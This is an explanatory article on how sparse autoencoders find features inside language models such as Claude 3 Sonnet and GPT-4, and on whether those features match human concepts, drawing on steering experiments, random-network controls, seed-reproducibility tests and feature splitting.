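# How humanlike are the concepts inside language models? Findings from dictionary learning

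## How dictionary learning looks for concepts in a language model

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to continue text that people wrote. Their output sounds human, but the categories they use to compute it may not be humanlike. A well-known internet drawing illustrates this possibility by showing the model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, behind a smiley-face mask.

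Dictionary learning is one of the main methods for studying what happens inside a language model. It breaks the model's internal activity into a large number of units called features, many of which seem to match things people have words for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in code. How strongly this resemblance suggests that the model's concepts are humanlike depends on how the method finds the features.

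### Neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. (The word also refers to how strongly a single unit responds.) In some layers, each number in the list is the output of one built-in unit, called a neuron. The obvious way to look for concepts is to collect the texts on which each neuron's output is high and see what they have in common. A neuron that responded only to dogs would be a good candidate for the model's concept of a dog.

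Most neurons have not appeared to respond to only one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examined a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a unit that responds to only one thing monosemantic. It is now disputed how common truly polysemantic neurons are, because Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its classic examples.

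There are two possible explanations for the citations-and-Korean neuron. The model may really have a category that covers those four things, in which case its concepts are very strange. Or it may have more ordinary categories that it spreads over many neurons, in which case a single neuron is the wrong unit to look at. Dictionary learning assumes the second explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986 on concepts distributed across several units.

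### Concepts as directions

An activation of 512 numbers is a point in a space with 512 axes, one per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed recipe: so much of this neuron, so much of that one, less of a third. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each feature as a direction, and the activation is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write it as

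$$x_{f_1}W_{f_1} + x_{f_2}W_{f_2} + \dots$$

where $W_{f_1}$ is the direction of feature 1 and $x_{f_1}$ is how strongly that feature is present.

The best-known evidence that language models store concepts as directions comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as if the space had one direction for gender and another for royalty. Directions are also easy for a network to use. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the numbers it receives, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, while any more complicated format would take several.

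The hypothesis requires only that the activation be a plain sum of features; a feature itself can depend on the text in a very complicated way. Elhage and colleagues point out that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Researchers who look for directions on the basis of the hypothesis still have to work out which directions are features.

### Superposition

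A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. A language model could plausibly use far more features than that. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a feature for every person who has ever appeared in writing. The superposition hypothesis holds that models store more features than a layer has neurons by letting the directions overlap a little. In spaces with many dimensions, a small overlap makes room for many more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

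The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, in a layer of two neurons. Elhage and colleagues show that if the three matter equally and occur equally rarely, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

- A is (1, 0)
- B is (−0.5, 0.87)
- C is (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure how strongly a feature is present, we multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and add up the results. We then apply a ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero.

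| Features present | Reading of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the overlap produces false readings on B and C, but these are negative, so the ReLU removes them. When two features are present, they interfere, and each one's reading is half what it should be. When all three are present, they cancel out.

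So the scheme works only if collisions are rare. Suppose that three features are each present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others. At least one is then present on about 2.97% of tokens, and two or more on about 0.03%, so collisions occur on roughly 1% of the tokens where any of the features is present. If each feature were present on half of all tokens, that share would be 57%. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent most of the time.

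In this example, the first neuron's activation rises with A and falls with B and C, while the second's rises with B and falls with C. Someone who studied each neuron separately would find two polysemantic neurons and no sign of three distinct features.

Packing features more tightly makes the errors worse. Five features can be arranged as a pentagon in the same two neurons. If the two features on either side of a third are both present, those two each read only 0.19, while the absent one between them reads 0.62. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blogger's introduction to the subject, gives the example of "dog" and "heart" together being read as "apple".

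Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements on their own. They trained tiny networks to compress a set of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. One network had two dimensions for five features of varying importance, and how many it stored depended on how often the features were absent. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without a ReLU, the same network never stored more features than it had dimensions. The researchers thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

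When two features tend to occur together and a toy network has room for only one, it stores their sum and discards the difference between them. A network with limited room can therefore combine two things that a person would keep apart.

A neuron can also become mixed without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to only one situation, the model predicts that case perfectly and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it responds to two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss drops to about 0.7. The mixed neuron gives better predictions, even though no directions overlap. Bricken and colleagues had tried to train models in which each neuron responded to a single concept,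 but arguments like this persuaded them to analyze models that were already trained instead.

### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is right, finding features becomes a well-defined mathematical problem: given many activations, find a set of directions, more numerous than the neurons, such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. This is called dictionary learning, and it is decades older than language models. Solving it exactly would take far too much computation at this scale, so researchers approximate it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to copy activations through a bottleneck. The SAE has plenty of units, and the bottleneck comes from a penalty for using them.

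*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used the following version on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The symbols are slightly simplified.

First, the encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The list of weights $w_i$ determines what the feature responds to, and the number $b_i$ acts as a threshold. The ReLU sets the feature to zero whenever the sum is negative, which is the case for most features on most tokens.

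Next, the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a fixed offset, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. The dictionary is the set of all $d_i$.

Training then adjusts every weight, threshold, direction and offset to make the following loss small, on average over all the activations:

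$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all active features, each multiplied by the length of its direction, $\|d_i\|$. Without this factor, the SAE could lower the penalty by making strengths tiny and directions long. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

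The triangle shows why the penalty can lead to the right directions. Suppose the activation is B's, (−0.5, 0.87). An SAE could rebuild it from the two neuron axes, with the first reversed, at strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a total of 1.37. With a dictionary entry that points along B, it needs only one feature at strength 1. Because a smaller total means a smaller penalty, training on millions of activations moves the dictionary towards the directions that occur by themselves.

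But the penalty can also lead the SAE to combine separate features into one entry. If two features at right angles are both present at strength 1, rebuilding them separately incurs a penalty of 2, while using a single entry that points halfway between them incurs about 1.41. If the pair is common enough, the SAE can lower its total penalty by giving the combination its own entry, even if the model doesn't treat it as a unit. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of features for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics texts. The penalty might have fused two separate features, "the" and physics. Or the model might represent the combination itself, because that lets it predict a physics noun more precisely than adding the effects of two separate features would. They leaned towards the second explanation but didn't rule out the first.

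The SAE is trained on the model's activations without any human labels. Its loss doesn't reward features for matching words, categories or anything else a person would recognise, so if the features resemble human concepts, nobody put those concepts in by hand. The SAE also gets no information about what the model does with an activation afterwards, so the model's later behaviour can serve as an independent check on the features.

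People still influence the results in other ways. They wrote the text that the language model learned from and the text on which researchers record its activations. Researchers also choose the dictionary size and the value of $\lambda$. Bricken and colleagues could find no satisfactory single measure of success, so they relied partly on whether the features "seem interpretable" when they looked at them. This mildly selects for humanlike results, though it selects among whole training runs rather than single features.

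### What counts as a feature

So far "feature" has meant both a direction in an SAE's dictionary and the thing in the model that the direction is supposed to match, a true feature. A dictionary direction is easy to define, but Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a true feature and were not quite happy with any of them.

The broadest definition of a feature is any function of the input. This is too broad, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not, yet all three fit the definition.

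Elhage and colleagues rejected another definition, that features are properties people can understand, even though it fit all the examples that had prompted the research. They rejected it because a network might compute with something people do not yet understand. Their example was AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. If it has discovered some chemical structure that matters for folding, that structure should count as a feature even though no chemist would recognise it at first. If the definition had required human understanding, every feature would have been humanlike by definition, and researchers could not have investigated whether features are humanlike.

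"Toy Models of Superposition" uses a working definition of a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. The paper acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply to properties that researchers have seen only in superposition, where it is most needed, because nobody has the larger network in which to look for the neuron.

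Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

### Three meanings of "humanlike"

Calling a feature humanlike can mean that people recognise what it responds to. For example, someone reads the texts that activate the feature most strongly, sees that they are all about dogs, and can then predict which new texts will activate it. This is the easiest sense to check, but also the most likely to mislead. An SAE learns from activations, which contain information about the text whether or not the model uses it, so a feature can track dogs accurately without affecting what the model does.

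It can also mean that the model uses the feature in a way that fits the concept. If a feature stands for dogs, setting it to zero should make the model's predictions worse in texts about dogs, and setting it high should push the output towards dogs. Testing this requires changing the feature's value while the model runs. Bricken and colleagues wanted the features in a good dictionary both to respond to a concept and to affect the output in a matching way.

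A feature can be recognisable to people, and the model can use it as its label suggests, without it matching a human category. For example, the model may well use a feature for "the" in physics texts just as that label suggests, but people do not sort the word "the" by academic subject. To find out whether features are organised as human categories are, we also need to know whether the model has something like one concept of a dog or forty narrow ones, whether dogs lie closer to wolves than to cars, and whether a labrador is a better example of a dog than a chihuahua.

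## What people found when they read the features: three studies, 2023 to 2024

Between October 2023 and June 2024, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI trained SAEs on three language models of very different sizes and read the resulting features. Bricken and colleagues started with a one-layer model because it probably had fewer true features to find and because a feature's effect on its output is easy to calculate. Templeton and colleagues then tested whether the method would work on a model that people used, Claude 3 Sonnet. About two weeks later, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reported a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens.

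| | Bricken and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | One layer, 512 neurons | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
| Source of the activations | The layer of neurons | Halfway through the model | Five-sixths of the way through |
| Features | 4,096 in the main run | About 1, 4 and 34 million | 16 million |
| Dead features | 4% | 2%, 35% and 65% | 7% |

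A dead feature is a dictionary entry that stays at zero on every token of a large sample. The largest Claude dictionary had only about 12 million features that were not dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died when they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced the number mainly by starting each feature's encoder weights parallel to its direction and by training dead features to reconstruct what the active features missed.

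They also replaced the sparsity penalty, which grows with every feature's strength and so pushes all strengths below the values that would best rebuild the activation. Their TopK encoder computes a strength for every feature, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. Researchers can then choose directly how many features are active at once, but every token gets the same number, which is probably not ideal.

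### Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge and errors in code

To test a feature's label, researchers need an independent way to tell whether the concept is present. Arabic script is convenient because a simple program can identify it by its character codes. Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data, but 81% of the tokens on which one feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active.

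The feature doesn't cover all Arabic script. It often misses the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", where a second Arabic-script feature is active instead. Many Arabic characters also take up two tokens, and the feature is usually active only on the last one. "Arabic script" is a good description of the feature, but no reader of Arabic would exclude these cases.

The researchers then set the feature to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts. Next they prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value. The model generated Arabic script, even though nothing in the prompt called for it.

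Someone who looked only at neurons would have missed all this. The researchers searched the 20 texts that most activated each neuron and found Arabic script in only one text, for one neuron. Eighteen of that neuron's other 19 texts were in English. But the researchers had deliberately chosen features that were easy to test. They also found features that were harder to test, such as one for text about fantasy games, which no simple program can pick out.

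Claude 3 Sonnet's features are harder to check this way because many stand for more abstract concepts. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). For one of the four, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, nearly all of the strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include references to similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions.

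The researchers also gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In each language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. So the feature can't be responding only to the English words "Golden Gate Bridge".

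When the researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours in May 2024. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and its love story was about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

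The code error feature was harder to interpret. Templeton and colleagues first saw it respond to a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It also responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme code, so it wasn't specific to Python. Nor was it a feature for typos in general, because it didn't respond to "rihgt" in English walking directions, and it did respond to code that divided by zero or set a message to repeat −1 times. The label "error in code" fits all of these cases. The researchers didn't show that the feature covers every kind of error, and they suspected that many other features cover particular kinds.

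Steering gave matching results. Setting the feature to three times its normal maximum made the model respond to a correct program with a made-up error message. At minus five times the normal maximum, the model treated a faulty program as if it worked and gave 3 as the sum of 1 and 2. In one variant it also rewrote the program without the mistake, though this depended on small details of the prompt.

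Another feature is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It also responds to a function that does no adding but calls another function that does. When the researchers increased its activation on a program that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. The feature seems to follow what the code does, since the function's name doesn't indicate addition.

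### How much steering proves

Since an SAE never learns from the model's later behaviour, steering results that match a feature's label are real evidence for the label.

But these demonstrations set features to values they never take in ordinary use. Some are ten times the feature's maximum, and others are negative, which the ReLU normally prevents. Steering at such values shows how a direction can affect the output, which may differ from its normal effect.

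Switching off a feature that is already active is a gentler test. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and switched off each active feature in turn. The two that did most to make "sad" more likely than "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Some highly active features had less effect on the answer. Leaving aside features that respond to the start of a text, the second and third most active on average were for the "be" in "want to be" and for the word "alone".

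The published examples were also a small selection. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) more systematically tested 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias and politics. The model did about as well as usual on a general knowledge test within a moderate range of steering, but its scores fell sharply outside that range.

Even within the range, a feature's label did not reliably predict its effects. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, but raised its age bias score by 13%. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected. It also increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, whereas the immigration feature changed them by only about 4%. Anthropic treats this as an off-target effect, and it does show that the label was too narrow. But the feature may still be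 humanlike, because people who hold one of these views often hold the other.

Later work suggests that a feature that recognises a concept may not be good at making the model produce it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) looked at the tokens that each feature's direction most directly promotes in Google's Gemma 2 models. For some features, these tokens matched the text on which the feature was active, and for others they matched what the model generated under steering. The second kind steered the model much better than the first, even when features of the first kind seemed relevant to the concept.

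The effect of steering also depends on its strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined features that were most active on text in which an AI points out that it is an AI. Under steering, the output switched instead to a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model. Researchers usually try only one typical strength, so they can miss such a switch and keep a label that describes the feature's inputs but not its effects.

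None of this undoes the results for Arabic script or code errors, where several kinds of test agree.

### Features picked at random

Striking examples are easy to find among millions of features, so ratings of random samples matter more. In Bricken and colleagues' study, one author rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. He read texts from the whole range of activation strengths, because many neurons seem to respond to one thing if you read only the texts that activate them most. He gave each interval of activation strength up to 14 points for how confident he was in his interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the texts and the output tokens that the feature or neuron made more likely.

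He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis. The difference is large, but it depends on one person's judgement. The ratings were also less consistent at low activation strengths, which could mean that the learned directions were slightly off from the true ones.

Any specific pattern the rater can identify also scores well on the scale, so even the feature for "the" in physics texts could score very high.

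To test more features, the researchers used automated interpretability. Claude read examples of text on which a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. It then predicted the feature's activity on new text from the description alone, and it did better for features than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the description to judge which tokens the feature would make more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, against 50% for guessing. This second test is more informative for our purposes because it checks a feature's effects. The advantage over neurons was much smaller in this test than in the human ratings.

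Templeton and colleagues ran the prediction test on 100 random features and 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, and the features again clearly outperformed the neurons. They also found that most of the SAE's features were not simply rediscovered neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3.

The GPT-4 results were more mixed. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024), a summary for general readers, shows a feature for things being flawed, especially people. The texts that activate it include one about bad days, one about the "warts" of programming languages and one about imperfect churches. Gao and colleagues mention features for technical concepts such as algebraic rings, and others that respond to the same concept in several languages. But they say a large fraction of random activations, especially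 in GPT-4, are "not yet adequately monosemantic". OpenAI likewise reports that many features activate in no clear pattern, or sometimes activate on text unrelated to their usual concept. It also says it has no good way to check whether an interpretation is valid.

Automated scores don't solve this, because a description can score well and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored high on an earlier automated test, although it also matches many texts in which the feature is inactive. They expect the problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, where features are more specific.

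*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used a different check, which was to generate new texts that fit a feature's description and see whether the feature responded. Eight features with automated scores above 0.9 didn't respond at all. Three of them may have failed because the new texts began with the relevant words, but that doesn't explain the other five. Some other features had low automated scores even though they responded reliably and looked understandable to a person.

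### How much of the model the features cover

Even if every feature in a dictionary had an accurate label, the dictionary might still leave out much of what the model does. Researchers usually measure this by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's rebuilt versions and checking how much worse its predictions become. Bricken and colleagues found that this worsened predictions 21% as much as switching off the whole layer did, so they reported that their features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution.

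They considered this an overestimate because switching off a layer does so much harm that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. They got similarly high percentages when they trained a new model with a small layer in place of the original.

The GPT-4 study shows how misleading the measure can be. Its dictionary scores 98.2% by the same method, but when Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the rebuilt activations, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The second figure gives a much better sense of what the dictionary leaves out.

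Neither figure depends on whether anyone understands the features. Gao and colleagues examined that question in GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model. They explained each feature with simple patterns of tokens, some of which could contain gaps, then replaced the features' real values with the values the patterns predicted. At best, the model did better than one that predicts each token from the previous token alone, a very weak baseline. The replacement lost most of what the SAE had captured. Descriptions in ordinary English can express more than these patterns can, so the result is probably too pessimistic about labels in general, but it shows that an explanation of a readable feature can leave out much of what the feature does.

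Templeton and colleagues tested coverage by starting with information that Claude 3 Sonnet could recall and looking for matching features. The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. The researchers gave it each borough's name, took the five features that were most active on the last token, had the model write descriptions of them, and asked a person whether any description picked out that borough. Even in the largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

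Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all four, the chance of finding a feature for a concept depended on how often the word appeared in text, and larger dictionaries had features for rarer words. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens.

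A missing feature is hard to interpret. The SAE's training text was very similar to Claude's, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other, and either could have failed to learn it. The model may also have no separate unit for the concept. It could represent New York City, for example, by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. If so, even a perfect dictionary would have no entry for the city, although the model represents it and people think of it as a single thing.

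The researchers thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that finding the rest with the same methods would take far more computing power than training the model took. OpenAI suggested that a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features.

One well-tested example, such as the code error feature, shows that a language model can contain a feature whose effects match the concept people recognise in it. Working out what share of a model's features are like that requires knowing the total number. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total for Claude 3 Sonnet, and they weren't sure that "all the features" was the right way to think about it.

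## Tests of whether the features belong to the model or to the method

An SAE produces a dictionary from any set of activations, whether or not the model computes with anything like the entries in that dictionary. Researchers have tried to separate the model's contribution from the method's in two main ways. They can remove something that should matter, such as the model's training, and check whether the features get worse. They can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the SAE's random starting values, and check whether the features stay the same.

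### Models that have learned nothing

Before training, a language model has random weights and no concepts. If an SAE finds readable features in an untrained model, those features must come from the text or the method.

Bricken and colleagues made a random network by shuffling the weights of their trained one-layer model. Most of the features they found in it responded to a single token, and others made no sense. Automated interpretability scores also differed between the two models, so the trained model's features seemed to belong to the model rather than to the method.

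*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a less reassuring result from a similar test on open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The researchers replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and used automated interpretability to score 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model they tested, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced every token's input with fresh noise, so that a repeated word had a different input each time.

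This last condition suggests an explanation. A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles every "dog" in much the same way. If the input is a sum of a few directions $d_i$ with strengths $z_i$, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$W\sum_i z_i d_i = \sum_i z_i (W d_i)$$

which is a sum of equally few new directions. An SAE can find these, and "the word dog" is then an accurate description of one of them. Real networks also contain steps that aren't matrix multiplications, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this kind of structure and may even add to it.

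The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the random networks, features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained models, features in later layers responded to more. People can notice this difference by reading the features, as Bricken and colleagues did, but an automated score doesn't capture it, because a feature for the word "dog" can score as well as one for errors in code. Model size also matters, since random versions of the smallest Pythia models tested did get lower scores, and the model in the 2023 study was tiny.

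So a high average score is weak evidence that a model has learned humanlike concepts. Features that connect inputs with no tokens in common are much stronger evidence. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the English name of the Golden Gate Bridge, its Greek name and a photograph of it. Nothing in a random network would connect these inputs, so training must have produced the connection.

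### Dictionaries of random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised the SAE. In one version, every feature's direction kept its random starting value, and the SAE could learn only when to use it. In a milder version, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

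On Google's Gemma 2 2B, the restricted SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones. Descriptions of their features predicted the features' activity with an accuracy of 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. In a test of factual editing, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. This test copies feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language spoken there.

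The closest matches come from the milder version, in which the directions could still move during training, so the result is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to the direction training pushes it towards. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could still change these features substantially. When the directions stayed completely random, the editing score dropped to about 0.6. When the researchers fixed at random what each feature responded to, only about 30% of features had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate.

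Still, an editing score of 0.6 is high for untrained directions. In the editing test, the features to change are selected from more than 70,000, so some combination may work even if no single feature matches the concept. This is less likely to explain a result that comes from steering one feature, as in the Arabic script experiment.

The same researchers also tested SAEs on artificial activations, which they built from 3,200 known random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were present at a time, and some were far more common than others. Three SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The TopK design, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design recovered 3 of the 3,200.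 The test didn't include the ReLU design that Anthropic used. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. This seems right, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the directions they were built from.

### The same experiment with different random numbers

If features belong to the model, they should turn up again when someone repeats the experiment. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models on the same text from different random weights and then trained an SAE on each. For every feature in the first dictionary, they found the feature in the second with the most similar activity. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The Arabic script feature had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.91.

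Features that respond to the same text don't always promote the same tokens. For example, one matching pair responds to an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. The two features' activities had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on possible next tokens were negatively correlated. Both strongly promoted the full stop that comes next, and they differed only on tokens that were implausible there. The researchers suspected that those differences don't matter to how the model works.

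This agreement shows that the features aren't accidents of one model's training. But both models learned from the same text, and the same method could have divided both up in the same artificial way.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran a stricter test. They trained two SAEs on the same language model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. They paired the features of the two dictionaries as well as possible and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, and 42% in a small Pythia model with 33,000 features. Even after nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run.

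Some of these unshared features are easy to interpret, even though they depend on the seed. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary is 0.10, which means the two are almost unrelated.

How much the dictionaries agree also depends on how researchers build them. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap after longer training and less in larger dictionaries. They also found that ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller ReLU dictionaries had found over 90% of features in common. These differences may partly explain why the 2023 study found such good agreement. That study also compared when features were active, whereas Paulo and Belrose compared the SAEs' weights.

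*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a partial defence of SAEs. In several models and SAE designs, the features that recur across runs account for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Those that don't recur have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. They also tend to fall within the same small regions of activation space in every run, although their directions within those regions differ. The model does seem to have some structure in those regions, but the random seed determines the individual features and therefore the labels people give them.

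### One San Francisco or eleven

The number of concepts a model appears to have depends on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the smallest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, two in the middle one, and eleven in the largest. This pattern, called feature splitting, makes it hard to say whether the model has one concept of the city or many narrower ones.

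Some splits follow distinctions that the model uses. Bricken and colleagues studied features for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 features had one base64 feature, and their dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three was mostly active on letters and another mostly on digits. Few people would ever need that distinction, but it helps the model predict the next token. Two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so a token with only one digit is unlikely to be followed by another digit. The third feature responded to base64 that encodes readable text. The researchers hadn't been looking for any of these distinctions.

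Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain an ideal set of true features, many of them in tight clusters. If so, a smaller dictionary would still be a fair summary of that set, because its broader features would cover the true ones.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger dictionaries can also learn combinations of the basic units instead of the units themselves. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can represent them all, but a blue square then activates two features. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, even though the model has no separate unit for blue squares.

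In one test, researchers moved features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction of the model's activations, which means the smaller dictionary had missed something. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for "make sure", but a dictionary of 768 had nothing like it. Other features made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what was already there. Some of these resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features at once, which suggests that they were combinations of those features.

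They then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, to test whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science and scientists, famous people, German, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

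GPT-2 may still have a concept of Einstein, because the parts explain only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, leaving much of what distinguishes one feature from another unexplained. Features for related things may also point in similar directions because they have similar effects on the output, as Bricken and colleagues suggested. But the experiment shows that researchers can't count a model's concepts by counting dictionary entries. Leask and colleagues advise them to choose whatever dictionary size suits the task. They tested only two fairly small models and no dictionaries as large as those trained on Claude.

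### The case for basic units

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, revive the idea of true features, which they call atoms, in a testable form. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ atoms, and that the atoms occur in all combinations and at varying strengths. They prove that any dictionary with fewer entries than there are atoms must use at least $2K$ entries for some activations if it describes every activation exactly. Under these assumptions, a "blue square" entry is a poor substitute for "blue" and "square", because it fixes their relative strength, which varies across activations.

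They also prove, under further assumptions, that an SAE too small to hold all the atoms will still find the most common ones. As the dictionary grows, it should keep these and add rarer ones.

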